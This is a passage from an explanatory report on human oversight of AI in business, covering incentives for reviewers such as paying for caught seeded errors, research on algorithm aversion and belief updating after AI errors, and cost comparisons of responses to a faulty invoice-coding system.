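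The difference in time is large and statistically convincing, but accuracy differed by only one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. On a 10-point scale that also included the recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 74% when recruiters could override it. Out of every 100 recommendations, they overrode roughly 26, and changed about 11 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Collins argues that, if anything, the recruiters should have relied on the AI more. He also points out that the instructions used warmer wording for the better AI, such as saying it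 performed "very well" rather than "well", which could have affected behaviour. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

Dell'Acqua's argument implies that firms should design their AI to keep people engaged, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, while Collins's implies that they should take people out of simple prediction tasks altogether. On accuracy, Collins has the better argument, because a firm that can use the 85% accurate AI by itself has no reason to prefer either combination of recruiter and AI. But his conclusion depends on how little the recruiters could add, since they had only a few facts about each candidate and were right 72% of the time without help. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model assumes that people who make an effort always reach the right answer, which wasn't true of his recruiters.

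Clerks can judge an invoice better if they can look up the contract or ring the supplier. If they can only look at the same invoice as the AI, their overrides may do more harm than good. Managers can find out whether overrides help by logging each one and checking later whether it was right.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models how people with limited capacity decide how much effort to put into each project. In the model, a better AI always improves the combined result if people judge its abilities accurately. If they overrate it, they cut back their own effort too far, and a better AI can make the result worse. This finding is theoretical, but it suggests that managers should correct people's beliefs about the AI before they consider using a worse one.

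### Paying for attention

Accurate beliefs don't solve Bastani and Cachon's incentive problem, though, because motivating careful review still becomes more expensive as AI improves. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, leaders might rationally respond by adopting the AI later, using it without oversight, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*. A worker who makes an effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), and the effort costs the worker *c*(*e*). The finished output is therefore correct with probability 1 − *p* + *p*·*q*(*e*). If the firm pays *R* for each correct output, the worker expects to gain

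*R*·[1 − *p* + *p*·*q*(*e*)] − *c*(*e*).

The worker will add effort until the extra reward equals the extra cost, which means

*R*·*p*·*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

If *p* halves, *R* has to double to produce the same effort. But the firm pays *R* for nearly every output, including all those the AI got right without help, so the expected payment per output grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*.

In the invoice example, suppose again that a check takes effort that the clerk values at $1 and catches 70% of errors. With a faulty system, a check raises the chance of a correct result by 1.4 percentage points, so the firm would have to pay about $71 per correct invoice to make checking worth the clerk's effort. With a sound system, a check adds only 0.07 points, and the payment rises to about $1,430. For an audit of 300 invoices, which takes $300 worth of effort, the firm would pay roughly $21,000 with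 a faulty system and $429,000 with a sound one.

The proof assumes that workers never have to pay the firm. A fine of $1,430 for each missed error would give the clerk the same incentive at little cost to the firm, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

More elaborate bonuses don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues also consider any payment rule that depends only on whether outputs are correct. For one such rule to sustain effort at every error rate, its cost must grow without limit as errors disappear, though possibly much more slowly than 1/*p*. A firm could save a great deal by designing a rule for its own situation. For example, a single bonus of about $1,730, paid only if no errors remain after the audit, would be enough to make the clerk check all 300 invoices from a reliable system. However, a clerk who checked nothing would still earn that bonus 74% of the time. The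 firm would also have to know the right code for every invoice, and if it did, it would have little need for the clerk's audit.

The solution that Yin and colleagues propose is to pay for catching seeded errors, which the firm has planted and can therefore recognise. If a fraction ρ of the outputs contain a seeded error and the worker receives a bonus *b* for correcting each one, a worker who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort at which

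ρ·*b*·*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

The AI's own error rate no longer appears in the equation. If 15 of the 300 invoices in each audit contain seeded errors, each check has a 3.5% chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of about $29 makes checking worthwhile. Whether the AI errs on 2% of invoices or almost none, a clerk who checks everything will earn about $300 a month, which is what the effort is worth. With fewer seeded errors, each bonus must be larger, but the total stays the same.

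The proof applies to rational workers, and Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated workers. In one test, the simulated workers responded between a quarter and three-quarters as strongly as the designer expected, and the scheme still gave more precise estimates than methods without seeded errors for the same budget.

An experiment by Holstein and colleagues shows how a bonus can go wrong. They asked 180 people to identify distorted images with help from an AI. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus if they had solved the image themselves and the AI had low confidence on it.

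Without a bonus, people accepted the AI's answer outright about half the time. The flat bonus reduced this to 13% and the targeted one to 20%. But many people with the flat bonus chose to solve an image themselves and then submitted the answer the AI had just shown them. The rate was 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches were probably honest agreement, but participants' comments confirm that some people did it for the bonus.

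Average accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The researchers report these differences as highly significant, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people. Differences that small are normally well within what chance would produce, so the significance may come from how the analysis weighted the data. The effect on behaviour is much clearer. The flat bonus paid people for appearing to work independently, and many did so.

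Seeded errors are harder to exploit because a clerk can't correct one without finding it. The bonus should still require the right code, or clerks could earn it by rejecting every invoice.

### Making seeded errors work

Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. Laboratory experiments support the principle. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to reduce the prevalence effect had failed, but that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting targets during later periods with few targets and no feedback. The result fits the DiagnosUs experiment, in which feedback with more blasts also reduced misses. Neither study measured how much threat image projection improves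 detection at a real checkpoint.

Seeded errors could therefore help clerks by making a check more likely to be rewarded and errors less rare. A firm might begin each audit with a short practice session containing many errors, then scatter a few more among the real invoices. Telling clerks which seeded errors they missed also gives them the kind of feedback that preceded the programmers' improvement.

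The main danger is that clerks will learn to recognise the seeded errors. Yin and colleagues show that a worker's incentive to check an ordinary output depends on how likely they think it is to be seeded. If the planted mistakes are so obvious that clerks put that probability at zero for everything else, they have no reason to check the rest carefully. The firm can avoid this by reusing errors the AI made, which its log should contain, but it would have to disguise the old invoices, for example by changing their dates and reference numbers. It could also alter correct codes itself, which is easier on a large scale but more likely to produce mistakes the AI would never make.

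Seeded errors from the log include only mistakes that somebody has already found. Clerks may catch 90% of those and still miss a kind of error nobody in the office has thought of. A few seeded errors also give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the clerks catch 14 of 20, the true rate for errors of that kind could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

More frequent errors are also likely to produce more false alarms, as they did on DiagnosUs. If clerks begin to overrule correct codes, the audit could add errors, so managers should count wrong objections as well as the errors clerks catch. Managers also need to remove every seeded error before payment and exclude it from the AI's recorded error rate.

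### Other ways to improve a check

Clerks could also state how likely an invoice is to be wrong instead of approving or rejecting it. When Epping and colleagues pooled yes-or-no answers from nine DiagnosUs users whose feedback included 20% blasts, the combined answers missed 28% of the blasts. Averaging probability estimates missed fewer blasts, because a user who thinks an image is probably harmless can still express some doubt.

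The researchers also used the images with known answers to correct people's estimates. If *p* is the stated probability, the corrected probability *f* satisfies

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α·ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β.

A positive β raises every estimate, and α stretches or compresses the differences between them. Correcting only each person's estimates made things worse. Individual users then missed about 60% of blasts on average, and the group averages of the corrected estimates were too low. In one set, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. After the researchers also corrected the group averages, the pooled answers missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of other images. An accounts department could seed errors to get the known answers this method needs, but it would have to seed many, and blasts were much more common on DiagnosUs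 than errors are in a sound invoice system.

Another remedy is to have clerks choose a code before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less often if the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer. The participants liked these designs least.

For an audit, it may be worth having clerks code invoices without seeing the AI's answers. Clerks who code correctly 99% of the time will catch about 99% of the AI's errors, compared with 70% in an ordinary check, provided they don't share its misunderstandings. The firm then needs about 300 clean checks instead of 430 to show that the error rate is below 1%. If an ordinary check costs $5 an invoice, this method is better value as long as it costs less than about $7. With a sound system, most disagreements will be the clerks' mistakes. In an audit of 300 invoices,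 the clerks will make about three errors and the AI only 0.3, so somebody else needs to settle each disagreement before it goes in the log.

Whichever method the firm uses, reviewers need access to facts that don't come from the AI. A clerk who sees only the AI's summary of an invoice can check that the code fits the summary but can't tell whether the summary is right. With the original invoice, the contract and the tax rules, the clerk can look for contradictions. It also helps to ask what kind of invoice would expose a particular misunderstanding, as the charge and equal refund did for the programmers.

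A second AI could do some of this work without getting bored, but it may share the first one's errors. It can also learn to miss what people miss. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on the pooled yes-or-no answers that had missed 28% of blasts, and the models missed 24%. If a firm trains a checking model on invoices its clerks have approved, the model may learn to approve the same mistakes. Managers should test it with seeded errors, as they would a clerk.

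Firms can also direct people's attention to work where errors are common. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look. In the earlier example, the AI miscoded 0.1% of 9,500 routine invoices and 10% of 500 unusual ones. A clerk would find an error in about one of every 14 unusual invoices checked, compared with one in 1,400 routine ones. Checking all the unusual invoices would cost $2,500 a month and prevent about $70,000 of losses. Errors in unusual invoices would be frequent enough to keep most clerks alert, so the firm could use seeded errors only in its audit of routine invoices.

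## Why people over-react to some errors and under-react to others

When a clerk eventually finds an error, the managers will change their opinion of the system. In the invoice example, an error on the first invoice anyone checks should raise the probability of a fault from 5% to 51%. The same error after 200 correct outputs should raise it to only about 2%, because the correct outputs had already lowered it. Managers over-react if their opinion changes more than Bayes' rule warrants and under-react if it changes less, and experiments have found both.

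### The original experiments on algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with almost 2,400 participants. In three, people used application data to forecast how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kind of data.

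In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, human forecasts, both, or neither. Each group that saw forecasts saw 15 for students or 10 for states, along with the right answers. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human was usually the participant, but in the last study it was someone else. In the remaining study, everyone saw both kinds of forecast.

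Human forecasts had more error than the model's every time, by 15% to 29% for students and 90% to 97% for states. Two reanalyses of the data report how many people chose the model. *An example data analysis* covers the first study, and *Reproducing the original findings* covers the largest.

| Forecasts seen before choosing | Chose the model, first study (students) | Chose the model, largest study (states) |
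|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 54% |
| Their own | 63% | 60% |
| The model's | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Of the people who saw both human and model forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In the experiments, people abandoned the better forecaster, but it is less clear that they changed their beliefs too much. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts estimated that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts estimated 28%. The true figure was about 18%, so seeing the forecasts moved their estimate in the right direction but, if anything, not far enough.

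The clearest mistake was in people's choice of forecaster. After choosing, those who had seen both kinds of forecast estimated that the model would come that close 37% of the time and that they themselves would 32% of the time, yet 77% of them had bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

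None of the studies tested how people react to one clear error after a long good record. The model's forecasts for students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, so participants saw the model miss repeatedly. The researchers also don't know whether people would still avoid an algorithm that was many times better than the human. A sound invoice system makes a tenth as many errors as the old manual process, which is a much larger advantage than any model in these studies had.

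### Blatant errors

People also react to how obvious an error is. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In the first of their four experiments, participants avoided an algorithm that made such mistakes, though less so if the researchers had increased their expertise. In two others, one on numerical estimates and one on a language model's reasoning, blatant mistakes put participants off more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. They also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm.

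Some of what looked like prejudice against algorithms may therefore be a reaction to mistakes that look stupid, whoever makes them. The 2015 data offer slight support for this. People lost confidence in another human forecaster after seeing that person's forecasts, but seeing their own forecasts did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

If the AI in an accounts department codes a coffee delivery as machinery, everyone will notice, and a clerk will almost certainly correct it before it costs anything. A wrong tax category on a foreign credit note is harder to see and more likely to get through. Managers who react most strongly to obvious errors may therefore react most to the ones that cost them least, and may under-react to less visible ones because nobody has recognised them as errors.

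People still judge algorithms more harshly than humans for identical mistakes, at least when humans normally do the work. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 participants. In the first, either an admissions officer or an algorithm failed to pick out 16 of 30 applicants who would not graduate. The researchers told some participants that colleges normally used human officers for this work and others that they normally used algorithms. Participants then rated how serious and worrying the mistakes were, from 1 to 6.

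| Usual decision-maker | Human's mistakes | Algorithm's mistakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 4.23 | 5.01 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.60 | 4.91 | 0.31 |

The gap shrank mainly because people became harsher on the human, and only slightly because they became more lenient towards the algorithm. If the same holds in offices, managers will judge AI and clerks more equally as AI becomes the normal way to code invoices, but they won't necessarily become more relaxed about its errors.

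Judging an AI more harshly than a person for the same mistake is sometimes reasonable. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. The researchers say this assumption is often wrong, but it is correct for invoice software that nobody updates or corrects. A clerk who misunderstands a tax rule, by contrast, usually needs to be corrected only once.

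People also do not always prefer humans to AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. On average, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. Invoice coding seems to belong in the first group, provided the managers believe the software is good at it. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers consumers, found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, also found a small and decreasing reluctance. These averages measure general attitudes, though, and a manager who does not dislike AI could still over-react to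 an error.

### Errors on tasks that people find easy

An AI's error often looks stupid because people find the task easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people expect an AI to find the same things hard as humans do, a tendency it calls human projection. When judging people, it makes sense to infer low ability from a failure on an easy question and high ability from a success on a hard one. The same inferences can mislead when an AI's strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern.

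The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, and it did about equally well on questions people found easy and those they found hard. The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict another person's. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of people who failed a question, participants lowered their predictions by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They also lost more confidence after a single failure if the question was easier, and gained more after a single success if it was harder.

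Dreyfuss and Raux next ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. They paired real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question, so that the two answers in each pair were equally useless but one was odder. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back doesn't help, but it is still about car seats. A recommendation for baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

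About 450 current or expectant parents saw the more reasonable errors, and about 450 others saw the odder ones. Belief in the chatbot's performance dropped 80% more in the second group, and trust dropped 75% more. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to some parenting articles, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose the chatbot. Few people in either group then used it (3.3% and 1.3%, or roughly 15 people and 6).

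Whether an odd error or an error on an easy task deserves more weight depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the error is from a faulty worker or system than from a sound one. Suppose a competent clerk miscodes 0.1% of easy invoices and an incompetent one 5%, while for hard invoices the rates are 10% and 30%. Suppose also that a sound AI errs as often on easy invoices as on hard ones, and so does a faulty AI.

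| | Error on an easy invoice | Error on a hard invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for a clerk | 50 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio for the AI | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of a fault, if managers judge the AI like a clerk | 72% | 14% |
| Correct probability of a fault | 51% | 51% |

Managers who judge this AI as they would a clerk over-react to the easy error and under-react to the hard one. But not every AI is like this. In an earlier version of the example, the AI miscoded 0.1% of routine invoices and 10% of unusual ones, much as a person might. An error on a routine invoice may well be more informative there than an error on an unusual one. Managers can tell which pattern their AI follows by checking their log for the types of invoice it miscodes at the highest rate.

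The parents had no such log. Two equally useless answers may not be equally strong evidence about the chatbot, because bad chatbots might give the odder kind more often. The better reason to think the parents were misled is that Dewey answers a large majority of questions well. Neither group could know this, because both saw only failures that the researchers had selected.

The same habit can make people trust an AI too much. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people choose 60 times whether to delegate a maths problem to a human or an AI, and showed them the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and other human-like features, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything and 55% found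 the best policy. When it was presented as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% found the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that an AI's impressive performance on difficult invoices could lead managers to overlook its errors on simple ones.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected people to react more strongly to errors on easy tasks, but mostly did not find this. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Their bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after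 five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about one cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. However, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more.

The bids also suggest under-reaction. People who were indifferent to risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents between one error and five. The actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Some caution was reasonable, since ten attempts are a small sample and success on the new diagrams also depended on the participants' own instructions.

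The results may differ because these participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, whereas the parents had only their impressions of a few bad answers. Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may accept an AI with unfamiliar weaknesses as long as they can tell where those weaknesses are. The errors in their experiment followed a simple pattern.

### Slow updating and spillover

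The experiment by Biswas and colleagues described earlier is stronger evidence of under-reaction, because participants' beliefs moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, although the assistant's accuracy differed between tasks. A participant whose final estimate on one task was ten percentage points higher than another's typically started the next task three or four points higher.

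Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system's performance on one kind of work can be some evidence about its performance on another, which is the assumption behind partial pooling. But the tasks in their experiment had little in common, and slow updating made a bad starting point last longer. A manager who has seen an AI assistant write a poor memo may also start with too low an opinion of its invoice coding and need many correct outputs to raise that opinion.

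When one AI fails, people also trust other AI systems less. Biswas and colleagues describe two studies of this. Richardson and colleagues found a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and that people generalised less when a human had behaved the same way. Longoni and colleagues, who studied failures of AI in government, call this algorithmic transference and attribute it to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

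People are partly right to treat one AI system's error as evidence about others, since AI systems do share some errors, especially if they are built on the same model. But a chatbot's invented legal citation is weak evidence about invoice software, and the failure of an algorithm that shares neither a model nor a task with that software should hardly change managers' estimate of the software's reliability.

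The timing of an error also affects how people react to it. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than most studies to testing a single error. Its 364 participants, acting as military operators or social media moderators, each saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on the mistake's timing as well as its severity, even though timing made no difference to the AI's overall accuracy. The researchers warn that designers could raise trust by arranging for a sequence to end well. Under Bayes' rule, a late error deserves more weight than an early one only if the system may have changed.

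### Two theories that could reconcile the findings

The results conflict less if people respond too little to differences in the strength of evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this by giving 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. If *S* is the strength of a piece of evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, people behaved on average as if its strength were

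0.88 × *S*<sup>0.76</sup>.

Under this formula, people give the right weight to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. They over-react to anything weaker and under-react to anything stronger. The table applies the formula to the invoice example, starting from a 5% probability of a fault. The last row treats all 100 checks as a single piece of evidence.

| Evidence | True likelihood ratio | Ratio people would act on | Correct probability of a fault | Predicted probability |
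|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error on an unusually hard invoice, which a faulty system miscodes 12% of the time and a sound one 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| An error on the first ordinary invoice checked | 20 | 7.6 | 51% | 29% |
| Three errors in the first 100 checks after an update | 1,240 | 50 | 98% | 72% |

These predictions are inferences, because the experiment did not involve AI. They suggest that managers will under-react to most real errors and are likely to over-react only when an error is weak evidence. The formula also implies that people treat a single correct output as more than twice as informative as it is, which may be one reason they check less after success. This overestimate would not simply add up over a long run of correct outputs, because Augenblick and colleagues found that people also give too little weight to the number of signals.

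A manager could still be far too alarmed by a single error. Participants in the experiment started from even odds, whereas the managers start from a 5% chance of a fault, and research by Griffin and Tversky suggests that people pay too little attention to starting probabilities. A manager who treated the error as only 7.6 times as likely from a faulty system as from a sound one, but forgot that faulty systems are rare, would put the probability of a fault at 88%.

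The second theory concerns how people recognise that something has changed. In the experiments in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), a computer drew coloured balls from a bin of mostly red ones and might at some point switch to a bin of mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The correct estimate depends on the colours drawn, how different the two bins are and how likely a switch is. Participants paid too much attention to the colours and too little to the other two factors, a pattern Massey and Wu call system neglect.

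Suppose an AI codes invoices and nothing is known to have changed for months, so the managers put the probability of a new fault at 1%. The AI then miscodes an invoice of a kind that a faulty system gets wrong 20% of the time and a sound one 10%. This raises the probability of a fault to only 2%. Now suppose instead that the vendor has just replaced the model, and there is a 20% chance that the new version is faulty. The new version miscodes an ordinary invoice, an error about 20 times as likely from a faulty system as from a sound one. This raises the probability of a fault to 83%. A manager who puts the probability at about 40% after either error over-reacts to the first and under-reacts to the second.

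Massey and Wu stress that their prediction is relative. They expect people to over-react more, or under-react less, when the environment is stable and the signals are noisy than when it is unstable and the signals are precise. The theory would still hold if people over-reacted in every environment or under-reacted in every environment, as long as the difference went in this direction.

| Situation | Prediction from signal strength | Prediction from system neglect |
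|---|---|---|
| Lone error on a hard invoice, long-stable system | Slight over-reaction | Where over-reaction is most likely |
| Lone error on an ordinary invoice, long-stable system | Under-reaction | Unclear, since stability favours over-reaction and a precise signal favours under-reaction |
| Several errors on ordinary invoices soon after an update | Under-reaction | Where under-reaction is most likely |

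Both theories therefore suggest that managers will worry too much about an occasional error on a difficult invoice and be too slow to suspect a new model that makes several errors on ordinary invoices. The theories disagree about a single error on an ordinary invoice, which managers will probably argue about most. These are inferences, and no experiment described here tests them on AI errors after an update.

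The theories may also be too simple. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) model people who pay limited attention to several features of a situation at once. In their model, people who neglect one feature show the familiar pattern of over-reacting to weak evidence and under-reacting to strong evidence, while people who neglect several can over-react to both. Their experiments support the model. A blatant error might have this second effect if its oddness drew attention away from everything else, though this too is speculation.

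### Whether leaders react differently, and whether training helps

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. They made decisions alone, for small rewards, about systems they would never see again. Executives have more experience and more to lose, but there is some evidence that they share the same habits.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with a sample from West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The public rejected correct advice from an algorithm 45.1% of the time, and the West Point sample did so 44.4% of the time. Some people may have rejected the advice just because they were confident in their first answer, and neither group was reacting to an error it had seen. Still, the result gives little reason to think that people selected and trained for leadership are less prone to reject good advice.

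High stakes don't seem to remove the pattern either. Augenblick and colleagues analysed more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news carried little information, and too little when the outcome was near and news was informative. Market prices combine many people's beliefs with their attitudes to risk, so they are only indirect evidence about any one decision-maker.

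Massey and Wu give two examples of companies that misjudged a change. In the late 1980s, Xerox moved significant resources to a new method of making semiconductors because it wrongly believed the industry was switching. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market. Such stories are easy to find in hindsight, and Massey and Wu advise readers to interpret them with caution.

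A leader's position may matter more than temperament. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they were only evaluating it. The preference was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. If this extends to organisations, a clerk who must act on the AI's codes may be warier of it than an executive who reads about them in a report.

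Executives also tend to see an unrepresentative sample of an AI's outputs. Nobody tells the finance director about an invoice that the AI coded correctly, and clerks correct most small errors without mentioning them. The errors that do reach the director are likely to be the costly or absurd ones, with no count of the correct invoices. The experiments offer little guidance on this, because they usually showed people the successes as well as the failures. They also leave out blame and publicity, which can give leaders reasons to act on an error even when their estimate of the error rate has barely changed.

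Practice seems to help only a little. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, repeated the experiment with coloured balls, but kept each participant's pair of bins and chance of a switch the same throughout. The 240 students completed 20 rounds of ten draws each, earned money for accurate estimates, and were told after every round whether and when the switch had happened. Their system neglect decreased only modestly, and their average performance did not improve. Some groups learned, mainly where the two bins were very different and a strategy that worked in one round also worked in the next.

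Managers learn under worse conditions than these students did. They might see a few major updates a year, each affecting the software differently, and may never find out whether a suspected fault was real. Twenty rounds could take several years. Li and colleagues' results therefore suggest that experience alone won't teach managers how strongly to react to errors after an update. Other kinds of training, such as teaching people to do the calculation, might still work.

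Other experiments suggest that some of these biases can be reduced. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants with more practice misjudged both weak and strong evidence less. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people got better at learning where to use an AI when its humanlike features were removed. An accounts department can easily remove one such feature by not giving its software a name.

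Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion in *Interaction Context is Key*. The average effect was small (0.23 standard deviations), but changing the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55). Two of the methods they consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. Both might make managers more willing to use the invoice system, but neither would help them judge whether the system is faulty when, for example, they find three errors in the first 100 checks after an update.

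## Choosing a response to a failure

Suppose a clerk finds a miscoded invoice after 200 correct ones, and the managers put the probability of a fault at 2%. They can carry on as before, have the clerks check everything for a time, restrict the AI to some kinds of invoice, pause it while they investigate, or withdraw it for good. None of these options eliminates errors, because the clerks who would take over also make mistakes. The managers should therefore compare the AI with whatever would replace it.

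### What each response costs

If *p* is the probability of a fault, a month of unchecked AI coding costs an average of $20,000 + $380,000*p* in errors. Checking every invoice costs $50,000 and prevents 70% of those losses, so the total is $56,000 + $114,000*p*. Unchecked manual coding costs $200,000 in errors whether or not the software is faulty.

| Response, for one month | *p* = 2% | *p* = 13.5% | *p* = 51% | *p* = 100% |
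|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without checks | $28,000 | $71,000 | $215,000 | $400,000 |
| Check every invoice | $58,000 | $71,000 | $114,000 | $170,000 |
| Return to unchecked manual coding | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

When the probability of a fault is 2%, carrying on is the cheapest response. Above about 14%, checking everything is cheaper. Manual coding is never the cheapest response in the table. It would be only if a fault were very likely and the clerks caught fewer than about 62% of the AI's errors. If they caught 50%, for example, the probability of a fault would have to be above 74%.

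This comparison is a little unfair to the clerks, because the AI's work is checked and theirs is not. If colleagues also checked the manual work, its cost would fall to $110,000, well below the $170,000 for an AI that is certainly faulty. But that $110,000 excludes the labor of coding the invoices by hand. If that labor costs more than $6 an invoice, the manual work is no longer cheaper, and coding an invoice from scratch probably takes longer than checking one, which costs $5.

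Full checking also rarely has to last a month. If the first invoice anyone checks is wrong, the probability of a fault rises to 51%, but 142 clean checks in a row would bring it back below the break-even point. Those checks would cost about $710, and the clerks could finish them in a morning. If the system is faulty, the clerks have an 86% chance of finding another error within those 142 checks.

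Restricting the AI makes sense when its errors fall mostly on one kind of work. In the earlier example, it miscoded 10% of the 500 unusual invoices. Checking all 500 costs $2,500 and misses 15 errors, which bring the total cost to $32,500. Giving these invoices to the clerks instead is cheaper only if the clerks miscode fewer than about 3% of them. Invoices that are hard for the AI may well be hard for people too, so the managers should first find out the clerks' error rate on them.

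A pause and a withdrawal cost about the same in the first month. But a pause keeps the contract, the settings and the staff who know the software, so the managers can reverse it once they know whether the failure was a slip or a defect.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The ranking changes if a fault could do damage that can't be undone. Suppose a faulty system also has a 10% chance each month of sending $10 million to a fraudster. Clerks coding by hand would never make this mistake, and checks would catch it 70% of the time. This adds $1 million × *p* to the cost of carrying on and $300,000 × *p* to the cost of full checking.

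| Cheapest response | Ordinary errors only | With the possible $10 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Below 13.5% | Below 3.7% |
| Check everything | Above 13.5% | 3.7% to 35% |
| Pause and code by hand | Never | Above 35% |

An error on the first invoice anyone checks, which previously called for full checking, now calls for a pause.

Even these thresholds may be too lenient, because they are based on average losses, and one loss of $10 million counts the same in an average as a thousand losses of $10,000. A firm with $5 million in reserves would survive the small losses if they were spread over enough months, but not the large one. At a 2% probability of a fault, carrying on is still cheapest on average, but it leaves the firm with a 1.4% chance of ruin within a year, and managers can reasonably pay for checks to avoid that.

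Uncertainty is another reason to pause, because managers can end a pause when they learn more but cannot take back a payment already made. The argument is weaker when stopping also does lasting harm. Switching off software that warns nurses about sepsis could kill patients, and taking robotaxis off the road could lead to more crashes by human drivers.

### Cruise in 2023

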